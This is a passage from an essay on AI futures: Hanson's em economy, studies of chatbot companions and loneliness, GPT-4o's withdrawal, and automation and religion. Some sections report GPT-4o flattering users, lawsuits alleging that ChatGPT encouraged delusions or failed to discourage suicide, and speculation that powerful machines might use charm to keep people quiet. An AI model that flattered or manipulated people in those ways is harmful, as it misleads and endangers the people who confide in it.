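In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson starts from similar competition and expects human feeling to last, at least for a time. His "ems" are brain emulations, and an employer can train one for a job and copy it a million times. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, nearly all ems descend from a thousand or fewer exceptionally productive people. They earn barely enough to pay for their own computing and live mostly in virtual reality, where nothing is dirty and nobody goes hungry. They still fall in love, make friends and hold rituals. Employers copy successful teams whole, including the friendships within them. Many ems are religious, though Christians among them have to decide whether an em shares the guilt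 for its copy's sins.

Hanson's ems differ from us most in their attitude to death. An em can make a short-lived copy to do a few hours' work and then erase it, and Hanson doesn't expect the copy to resist. Reason's reviewer doubts that, since each copy would be a complete human mind with its own identity. If Hanson is right, ems would have lost the fear of death, one of the strongest human feelings. Much religion is a response to that fear, so their spiritual life would probably change too.

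Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thinks the book makes ems far too human. He argues on Econlib (2016) that employers would choose to copy humble workaholics with little personal life. In a second Econlib post (2016), he calls talk of ems' love lives and religiosity "silly." He also doubts that ems would be comfortable. Hanson thinks employers would rarely use pain, because modern firms don't. Caplan answers that modern workers can quit, and that regimes with slave labor used pain freely.

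Bostrom warned against assuming that hard-working copies would be miserable. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, he writes that what matters is how the copies would feel about working constantly and never seeing their loved ones again, not how we would. They might well enjoy it if employers copied people who loved their jobs. But even a happy mind would have lost much of human social life if it was content never to see its family again.

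### The retired humans

Biological humans in Hanson's scenario are a small minority who can't compete for jobs. They live far from the em cities, and most are comfortably retired on investments in an economy that doubles every month. Caplan objects to calling such people marginalized, arguing that they would still be in charge if they owned most of the wealth.

Humans might lose their property to ems. Hanson hopes that ems would leave it alone because both groups would rely on the same laws and banks. Caplan points out that ems would live through many generations in one human year. If 100 generations passed in a year and each had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, the chance of humans losing their property within a year would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, and within two years it would be 63%. The risk could fall over the generations if a long tradition of respecting property made theft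 less likely. But laws that people expect to last for centuries would have to survive thousands of years of em history.

Having human minds would not make the copies safe for biological humans either. Joy's essay cites Moravec on how dangerous a human could be "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot." Caplan, however, expects ems to be harmless because employers would choose docile people to copy. This would protect biological humans but make the copies less like them.

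### A 1% advantage

Suppose a computing center has room for a million copied minds. Half are sociable and spend their evenings with friends, while the other half only work. The workers earn a little more and can pay for more copies, so the ratio of workers to sociable minds rises 1% a year, reaching 1.01^*t* after *t* years. The last column shows what happens if the workers start out rare.

| Years | Sociable share, starting at 50% | Sociable share, starting at 99% |
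|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 27% | 97% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

After a century, the center is still a mixed society. After five centuries, the number of sociable minds has fallen from half a million to about 6,900, and after ten centuries it is 48. If the copies run a thousand times faster than people and the 1% applies to each year they experience, the first five centuries take six months of ordinary time.

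The result depends heavily on the limit of a million, because a shortage of computers or energy turns a declining share into extinction. If the center could expand without limit and the number of sociable minds grew by 2% a year, there would be about 20,000 times as many of them after 500 years, although their share would have fallen to 0.7%.

The example also assumes that friendship is a handicap, but selection favors whatever traits lead to more copies. For the fast-growing Amish, those include faith and fellowship. Employers, however, would look for other traits when deciding which ems to copy.

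### What decides between Bostrom and Hanson

Hanson and Bostrom differ most over how easily anyone could edit a mind. Hanson assumes brains are too complicated to improve much, so an employer who wants a person's skill has to take the person's loves and beliefs too. Bostrom assumes designers could eventually separate the skill from the rest. They also disagree about whether affection helps people work. Competition preserves friendship if teams of friends do better work than teams bound only by contract, but not otherwise.

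Hanson and Bostrom disagree less than they appear to, because Hanson expects the age of ems to last only a year or two before something just as different replaces it. He may be describing the beginning of a process and Bostrom the end. A copy running a thousand times faster would live through one or two thousand years in that time, long enough for a 1% advantage to matter a great deal.

Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to prevent anyone from challenging it. It could tax minds that only work and subsidize the others. In the example, a yearly tax of about 1% of the workers' computing space would cancel their advantage. But nearly all the workers would have to pay it. If 1% of the minds were workers who evaded the tax, they would spread as in the last column of the table and become the majority in about 460 years. An authority that could stop them could also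 decide which kinds of mind may exist, and it might choose badly.

Milder measures would slow selection. Computers can copy files exactly, so minds would vary only when someone edited them or they learned different things. A law could limit editing or give each mind the right to refuse to be copied. Societies could also keep the original scans and run them again if later copies drifted too far, which has never been possible in biological evolution. But a society that ignored these measures would grow faster than its neighbors.

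Recent progress in AI has made it less likely that copied human minds would do most of the work, as both scenarios assume. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, called his assumption that human-level intelligence would be hard to understand one of the most uncertain. Engineers still understand intelligence poorly, but they have built systems that do a great deal of skilled work without copying anyone's brain, probably decades before the first human upload. Employers may therefore have no reason to copy people. In that case, the only copies would be of people who wanted to go on living or whose relatives couldn't bear to lose them. These copies would face less pressure to give up love and play for work, but they would earn nothing and would depend on savings or generosity to pay for the computers that ran them.

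## Chatbots and AI companions: what they do to people's feelings and friendships

More than a billion people already talk to AI, so researchers can test part of Joy's worry directly, although nobody can yet study a copied mind. The effects they have found are mostly small. A conversation with a chatbot can ease loneliness for a while, and people grow attached to chatbots that behave warmly. The heaviest users tend to be lonelier and to see less of other people, but nobody has shown how much of this the chatbots cause.

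An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people use apps built for the purpose, such as Replika or Character.AI, but many confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### How many people confide in machines

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day, mostly to find information or get help with work. Only 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or roughly 11 million people, used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). These shares are much higher among younger adults (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

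| Age | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | Use them for companionship |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% |

Estimates of how many young people turn to AI for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. In interviews with 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 37% of those who used AI said they had at some point discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of those who had done so, or about 8% of all the children, said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people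 do.

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports a much larger number. Michael Robb, the organization's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had counted ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, although the survey defined companions clearly.

### Short conversations and loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a series of studies by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. That person was a stranger, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which is a lower standard than a friend. The companion also did better than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a chatbot built for practical tasks. The benefit appeared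 again in a week-long study, and the researchers attributed it mainly to people feeling heard.

Other trials have been less favorable to chatbots. In one that the review describes, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The comparison may have been slightly unfair, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may have forgotten earlier conversations. In 2025 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano reported a trial in which 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. There was no overall difference in the two groups' social health. But in a six-week trial of a well-being app, college students who used it felt better than students who didn't.

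### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type or to speak aloud, with ChatGPT's voice either neutral or more expressive. They also assigned the subject matter. Some participants chose their own topics, some answered personal prompts, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest discussed impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology.

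On average, the participants ended the month very slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because everyone in the trial used it and the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

The randomized comparisons are more reliable, and the differences were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who spoke with the chatbot ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

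The result that drew the most attention was that participants who talked to the chatbot longer finished lonelier, socialized less and depended more on it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though one averaged nearly 28. But the researchers did not assign people to talk for longer or shorter times, so the trial was in effect an observational study of heavy use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions they registered in advance, which were about voices and topics.

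A made-up example shows how this could mislead. Suppose 100 people start the month equally lonely, at 2.0 on a four-point scale. In the second week, ten of them go through a breakup that would raise their loneliness to 3.2 without the chatbot. They talk to it for 20 minutes a day, which helps a little, and they finish the month at 3.0. The other 90 talk to it for five minutes a day and stay at 2.0. The heavy users finish one point lonelier than everyone else, even though the chatbot helped them. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't correct the error here, because everyone was equally lonely then.

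The chatbot could also do harm that a short experiment would miss. Someone who feels less lonely after talking to it may not call a friend that evening, and after a year of such evenings they may have fewer friends to call. De Freitas and his critics could therefore both be right, since he is describing the effect over the next half hour and they are describing the effect over the next year.

### Following users for a year

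In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to try to find out whether loneliness or social use of chatbots comes first. They found that increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, which they measured with a single question about emotional isolation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said this was the more surprising result, since it is easy to see why lonely people would turn to AI.

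However, the result did not hold on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbot use might affect well-being. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

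Both links were weak. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average, higher than roughly five-sixths of users, would spend 0.17 standard deviations less time than average with people. By that route, their well-being would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower, a difference too small to notice in one person. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people who had lost friends turned to chatbots. Of the original participants, 63% did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform.

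The effect on some people can be large even when the average effect is small. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that research from the same Stanford laboratory found lower well-being among companion users with few social ties who sought emotional support from chatbots. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups but have not yet measured how much harm chatbots cause across a population.

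### Attachment to a warm machine

The best evidence on attachment comes from an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, which randomized how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted to befriend people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download and alter, by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

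At the first session, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder on average when each week's conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, though the two usually go together. In this trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

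At the end, participants could spend extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. Some of this may be politeness, but people who said goodbye also reported much more distress at parting.

Attachment brought no measurable benefit to health. After four weeks, people who used warm and cold versions of the AI did not differ discernibly in loneliness, social connection, anxiety or depression. People who discussed their emotions finished in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. As in the MIT trial, every group used AI, so Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of warmth, not of AI itself.

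Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was close to the moderate level, and models had been getting warmer since 2023. Kirk and colleagues suggest this trend arose because companies train models on what people prefer in short conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

Kurzweil predicted that people would come to believe machines have feelings. After a month with a warm version of a chatbot, participants believed more strongly that AI really is conscious than those who used a cold version, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, although most still thought it was not. The two versions were the same model with one adjustment, so people's beliefs seem to depend on how warmly a machine behaves, which is a poor guide to whether it feels anything.

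### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year and was popular for its warmth. It could also flatter users, and in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update within days because it made the model praise them too readily. GPT-5's replies were shorter and less warm. People could still read their old conversations, but when they continued one, the new replies no longer sounded like the same character.

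Some users complained because they had built their work around GPT-4o. Others grieved and wrote on the discussion site Reddit that they had lost a partner or a best friend overnight. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions there the next day, one user told him that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and OpenAI did so within days. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and called the sudden removal a mistake.

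GPT-4o lasted another six months. In late January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Its admirers protested again, but this time the company went ahead and retired it on February 13, the day before Valentine's Day.

Angry posts can't show how common such attachment is, because contented users had no reason to post. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time. Users of other chatbots have described similar grief. The UK AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community devoted to AI companions and found that users described "symptoms of withdrawal", such as anxiety and disrupted sleep, when chatbots went down, according to TechWorld BD's *One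 in three use AI for emotional support*.

A company can replace a chatbot's personality to launch a product. People lose human friends to death, distance and quarrels, but not normally in this way. GPT-4o's users had come to rely on something that somebody else controlled, as had Rita Leggett, who lost her seizure implant when its maker ran out of money. OpenAI decided whether to keep GPT-4o available, with no input from the model itself. In 2025 the company restored it because enough paying customers complained. By 2026 few people still used it, and the company retired it despite their complaints.

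Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, and the company also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The eight attorneys general allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

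### What people expect AI to do to relationships

Americans are more pessimistic about other people's relationships than about their own. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), 53% of adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected it to improve it. Tangermann reports in *New Poll Finds That Americans Loathe AI* that 50% expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to improve it.

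Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* reports that in February 2026 only 7% of people said chatbots hurt their own relationships and 6% said they helped. Another 35% saw no effect, which is nearly three-quarters of the people who use chatbots. More people thought chatbots helped their creativity (21%) than hurt it (11%). The results on loneliness were similar to those on relationships in a poll of 496 adults, Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026). About 45% said chatbots had not changed how lonely they felt, 10% felt less lonely and 5% felt lonelier.

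People may exaggerate the danger to others, or they may not notice what is happening to themselves. Both sets of answers could also be right, since the 2025 questions were about the future and the effects may build up slowly. Young adults use chatbots most for emotional support, but they are also more likely than adults overall to think chatbots do lonely people more harm than good. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots did more to hurt lonely people who turned to them, and 23% thought they did more to help. Among all adults, the figures were 39% and 19%, and many were unsure.

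Elon University in North Carolina put similar questions to specialists. For Anderson and Rainie (2025), in *Being Human in 2035*, more than 300 technology experts predicted how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035. For nine of them, more experts expected change for the worse than for the better, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035*:

- **Feelings and relations with others:** social and emotional intelligence, empathy and moral judgment, mental well-being, and trust in shared values and norms.
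- **Sense of self:** confidence in one's own abilities, agency (the sense of being in charge of one's actions), and identity and purpose.
- **Thought:** willingness to think deeply about complex ideas, and metacognition, which is awareness of one's own thinking.

The respondents were more hopeful about creativity, decision-making, and curiosity and the capacity to learn. Half expected mostly negative change in social and emotional intelligence, 14% expected mostly positive change, 19% expected an equal mixture, and 14% expected little change. Many worried that people would get worse at reading social cues and less willing to put up with the complications of human relationships.

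The experts were less pessimistic about humanity as a whole. Half expected as much change for the better as for the worse, 23% expected mostly change for the worse and 16% mostly change for the better, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. In a separate poll, Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*, the public expected more harm than good on all 12 traits, including social and emotional intelligence (55% to 9%) and empathy and moral judgment (49% to 8%).

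The expert figures describe only the people who answered. Elon invited specialists it knew of instead of drawing a random sample, so the percentages have no margin of error. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply, and knowing about technology doesn't make someone an authority on friendship. These limits make the survey more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast.

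### Friends that ask for nothing

These findings may show that human social nature is strong enough to extend to machines. People have long loved pets, mourned fictional characters and talked to the dead. They can feel heard by software, or want to say goodbye to it, without any change in human nature. Companions also appeal to people who have close relationships. In the first survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of the Character.AI users had a romantic partner. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had given up chatbots by then, which suggests that many people can use a companion without becoming dependent on it.

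The opposing view is that companions weaken social nature because they require nothing in return. A friend may need help moving house, or be in a bad mood on the day you most want to talk. Dealing with this teaches patience, and being needed is part of what people get from friendship. One teenager told CBS News, "When you're talking to AI, you are always right." Someone used to that may find a friend's disagreement harder to bear. Zhang and colleagues add that people who give time to a companion take it from family and friends, who never chose to use one. Amish churches restrict cars and telephones partly to keep members dependent on one another, and an AI companion has roughly the opposite effect.

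The first view is about emotional life, and the trials support it, since people readily form feelings for machines. The second is about social life, where a chatbot offers little mutual reliance, however kindly it talks. So machines might leave people with fewer friends without making them less capable of attachment. The evidence that this is happening consists of small correlations, and most users report no change. But studies that compare individual users would miss any effect on the friends those users withdrew from.

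Designers can influence how chatbots affect people's feelings and friendships. In the MIT trial, the text version of ChatGPT reminded participants of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages, by the researchers' automated count, and suggested social activities in about 15%. A companion that regularly encouraged people to spend time with their friends might do more good than one designed to keep them talking, but a company that earns money from the time people spend chatting would have little reason to build it.

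Better trials could settle some of this. Researchers could randomly assign people to use an AI companion or none for a year, then ask both the participants and their friends and relatives whether they saw one another less. Florence Enock of the Oxford Internet Institute has called for research on when AI support complements what people already have and when it risks replacing important relationships.

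### If machines held the power

We would learn little about Joy's future from even a perfect trial of this kind, because the people in it could close the app. Nobody in these studies needed the machine's goodwill to eat, keep a home or stay out of prison. People who did would have reasons to be pleasant to it, as servants have had with their employers. Some would probably come to feel real affection, as some servants did, but it would be hard for anyone to tell whether they would have chosen the relationship freely.

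Machines that no longer needed human customers might have no reason to be pleasant, or might use charm to keep people quiet. People might also lose the freedom to ignore chatbots, which are already always available.

The adults in these studies also learned how to love and quarrel from other people, years before they used a chatbot. Children who confide in AI at nine are learning some of this from machines. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children, which will show how children's use of AI changes, but those children will still have human parents and teachers. Researchers could not ethically raise children in a society run by machines, so they can't find out in advance whether human fellowship would survive there.

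## Religion where machines are common

About three-quarters of the world's people identify with a religion, according to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026). Intelligent machines might weaken religion by doing things for which people once turned to God, or by ending the belief that humans have a special place in the world. Some evidence shows automation weakening religion in the first way, but that evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Several major religions don't base human worth on being the most intelligent creatures, so the second danger is smaller than it looks.

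### The panel at Washington National Cathedral

In November 2001, Joy and Kurzweil joined the theologian Anne Foerst and the writer Bill McKibben at the Cathedral to discuss whether humans were becoming an endangered species. Joy warned of catastrophe, while McKibben feared a world that had gone beyond religion and delight. According to an attendee's notes, *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century*, McKibben said people were not philosophically equipped to go through such changes and still look anything like human beings. He thought the ability to refrain from doing something we can do, rather than the ability to invent, makes us human.

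Many religious practices depend on that kind of restraint. A person who could switch off hunger would give up very little by fasting. McKibben similarly argues in *Enough* (2003) that a marathon would mean less to a runner whose parents had engineered her for endurance. But refusing to switch off hunger might itself become a religious discipline. Kurzweil's answer at the Cathedral was about suffering. He said that if people two centuries earlier had decided they had enough technology, life expectancy would have stayed at about 35.

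Foerst defended technology on religious grounds, saying that people share in God's image when they create. She also rejected the idea that a being must pass a test to count as a person. When a literature professor asked about *Frankenstein*, Foerst said the story was about denying a creature's personhood because of external criteria. In her book *God in the Machine* (2004), she argued that any ability used as the test, such as language or reasoning, would exclude some human beings, including newborns and people with severe dementia. She based personhood on relationships instead, beginning with God's promise to human beings.

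If Foerst is right that human worth rests on God's promise, a machine more intelligent than any human does not reduce it. Her argument might also extend personhood to robots, which she welcomed. McKibben saw no need for robot companions when there were so many people to talk to. A harder problem for Foerst is that communities have often refused to treat outsiders as persons. If machines held power, humans would need them to accept her argument too, and a machine that didn't believe in God would have no reason to honor God's promise.

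### What Kurzweil means by a spiritual machine

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil treats being conscious as the essence of being spiritual. He predicts that machines will meditate, pray and attend real and virtual houses of worship, and will say they have spiritual experiences.

At the Cathedral, Kurzweil argued more broadly in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?* (2001) that evolution moves toward greater intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. He reasoned that because people describe God as having all of these without limit, evolution moves toward God but never arrives, and he called freeing thought from biology "an essential spiritual quest." He repeated the idea in PBS's *Ray Kurzweil Extended Interview*, saying that entities "become more godlike" at an exponential rate.

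Exponential growth can't close the gap Kurzweil describes, because a mind that doubled its intelligence every year for a thousand years would still be finite. He could reply that he is only describing a direction, just as a person can become more loving without ever loving perfectly. But the qualities on his list don't have to grow together, so a machine could become much more intelligent without becoming any more loving.

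Religious practice also involves duties, not only experiences and abilities. A Muslim who prays five times a day is fulfilling an obligation, whether or not a particular prayer is moving. A Jewish congregation traditionally needs ten adults for some of its prayers, so a member may go to the synagogue mainly because the others need a tenth. Kurzweil's account has little room for duties like these, or for worshipping something that people did not make and cannot improve.

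Kurzweil said that the future would be "post-biological" but not "post-human." The attendee who took notes at the Cathedral accused him of Gnosticism, an ancient religious current which held that the spirit should escape the material world. The attendee argued that Christians believe God became a human being with a body, so they should try to perfect their humanity rather than shed it. This objection would be less persuasive to Hindus and Buddhists, many of whom expect to be reborn in a different kind of body.

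### Whether automation weakens religion

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies. In the table, "high" means one standard deviation above average.

| Who took part | Exposure to machines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million people in 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Industrial robots in use | Importance of religion fell about 3% per decade where robot use was high, with no clear change where it was low |
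| More than 1 million people in 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots | A similar fall where growth was high, with no clear change where it was low |
| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Jobs that involve programming | Odds of believing in God 45% lower where exposure was high than where it was average |
| 238 workers at an Indonesian food factory, over three weeks | Use of AI at work | Correlation of −0.24 with religiosity a week later |
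| 1,371 people in an experiment | Reading about AI instead of other science | Religious conviction 0.7 points lower on a seven-point scale |

Jackson and colleagues think automation makes religion less useful for practical purposes. People have long prayed for rain or for a cure, and they pray more when they are ill or short of money. Earlier technology also met some of these needs without ending religion, but the researchers argue that AI is different because people think it can do things beyond ordinary human limits. In the experiment, participants associated AI less closely with the laws of nature than other scientific advances, and this statistically accounted for the difference in religious conviction.

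The comparison between countries controlled for wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity, but countries that install many robots may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Neither phones nor electricity predicted religious decline. The decline is slow. If 3% per decade means three percentage points, a country where 70% of people call religion important would take almost 70 years to reach 50%.

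The New Zealand result is less dramatic than it looks. If half the people in average jobs believed in God, 45% lower odds would mean that about 35% of people in the more exposed jobs did. Programming is also a poor measure of contact with AI, since most programmers in 2009 didn't work with it. For 5,542 people who answered at least six surveys, the researchers separated differences between people from changes in one person's life. When a person's exposure rose, the odds ratio for belief was 0.98, where 1 means no link. So the gap may exist mostly because people in programming jobs were less religious to begin with. But a general conflict between science and faith doesn't explain the pattern, because people whose jobs involved medicine were more likely to believe.

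The experiment is the only one of the five that assigned people at random, but it did not measure whether anyone lost their faith. Participants rated whether reading about an advance strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. One of the science passages explained photosynthesis, which a believer might well see as part of God's creation. No group read something neutral, so the researchers can't tell whether the difference arose because the AI passages lowered conviction or because the science passages raised it.

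### Other explanations for religious decline

Hedrih (2025), in *Modern social conditions are not the cause of decrease in religiosity*, describes an analysis of surveys from 1989 to 2020 in which national increases in security, education and city living did not predict a fall in religiosity. The results did not support a leading theory that people become less religious as their lives become safer and richer. This weakens one alternative to automation as an explanation for religious decline, but doesn't show that automation is the cause.

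Individualism is another possible explanation for religious decline. *Generational and Time Period Differences in American Adolescents' Religious Orientation, 1966–2014* reports that religious involvement among young Americans was low in periods when signs of individualism, such as materialism and a desire to be unique, were high. This is also only a correlation. Jackson and colleagues found that countries where people favored individual choice about matters such as divorce were much less religious, but these attitudes did not predict how fast religion declined.

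Cause and effect could also be reversed, if religious people avoid AI. *God or the Machine* (2026) reports surveys of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans in which people who were more religious had more negative attitudes toward AI. In the Indonesian factory, the link with AI use remained after Jackson and colleagues allowed for how religious the workers were at the start. But three weeks is a short time to observe a loss of faith.

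Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the five studies. A related claim, that thinking about God makes people more willing to accept decisions by AI, failed when other researchers retested it, according to the entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* in FORRT's database of replications. Recent American history offers a rough test of the automation theory. The Pew Research Center reported in early 2025 that the Christian share of US adults had stayed between 60% and 64% since 2019, after falling for many years. A large part of the population began using chatbots during that period. Religion did not suddenly collapse, though other factors may have sustained it.

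### Robot preachers

Religious institutions have also tried using machines. In 2017 a robot called BlessU-2 gave blessings in five languages in Wittenberg, the German town where Martin Luther began the Reformation. In 2019 Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced Mindar, a robot preacher in the form of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of mercy.

Jackson, Yam and colleagues, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, surveyed 398 visitors to Kodaiji who had heard either the robot Mindar or a human priest. They gave each visitor 1,000 yen (about $8) and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Among the priest's listeners, 80% donated, compared with 68% of Mindar's. The priest's listeners were also more likely to believe in God (62%, compared with 39% of Mindar's). The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the two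 groups had also heard different sermons.

A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, removed that difference. A robot and a human preacher delivered the same sermon on different days, chosen at random. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot donated about 27% less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. Because the researchers randomized days rather than individual visitors, and the study lasted only two weeks, a few unusual days could have affected the result.

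In a third study, 274 American Christians read the same sermon, but some were told that an AI program had written it. Those readers expected to feel one point less committed to their faith, on a ten-point scale, if they heard it at church.

The researchers' explanation is that people learn beliefs from those who visibly risk or give up something for them. Someone who says a blue mushroom is safe is more believable if they eat one. Celibacy and fasting are similar evidence of a priest's sincerity, but a robot gives up nothing. In Kyoto, the robot caused a clear drop in donations only among visitors who thought highly of human priests. The same theory may help explain the decline of Catholic belief in Ireland. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* examines how child abuse by clergy may have contributed to that decline.

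The outlook for human religion is fairly good. Machines can write sermons, but congregations may still want a preacher who can suffer and has something to lose. But a temple or church that replaced its clergy to save money could lose its members' trust.

### Prayer, scripture and confession with chatbots

People seem more willing to consult a machine in private. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. This seemed to be mainly because they sought moral advice from more sources in general. The Chilean and American surveys suggest that religious people dislike AI, but the findings are compatible because people can distrust a technology and still ask it questions.

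In a 2025 Pew survey, 73% of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The American group Catholic Answers launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and removed the character's clerical title within two days after a public backlash. But the same year, a chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus in a confessional booth for two months, and more than 1,000 people talked to it. About two-thirds of the roughly 230 people who gave feedback called it a spiritual experience. They had chosen both to try it and to respond, so they are probably not typical.

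Some believers use AI without treating it as an authority. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) describes interviews with Hindus who used AI to connect scripture to everyday situations. A 31-year-old man liked being able to ask religious questions without anyone judging him. A woman made videos of scripture stories with AI-generated pictures, which made the stories easier to remember. These uses could help a religion survive by making it easier to learn, although people who get answers in private may have less reason to visit a teacher or temple.

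A chatbot may also tell people what they already want to hear. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions in which some users asked AI to judge religious doctrines and treated its answers as a logical authority. One user felt that the system was confirming their conclusions, but also saw how easily it could "reinforce strong theological claims" without a credible religious source. Others contrasted this with religious teaching, which can challenge a person's preferences.

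AI might also favor some religions over others. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* examined how twenty models answered questions about leaving one religion for another. None urged anyone to convert, but their answers subtly favored some conversions over others. If such a bias swayed one in a thousand of 100 million people who asked, it would change the religion of 100,000.

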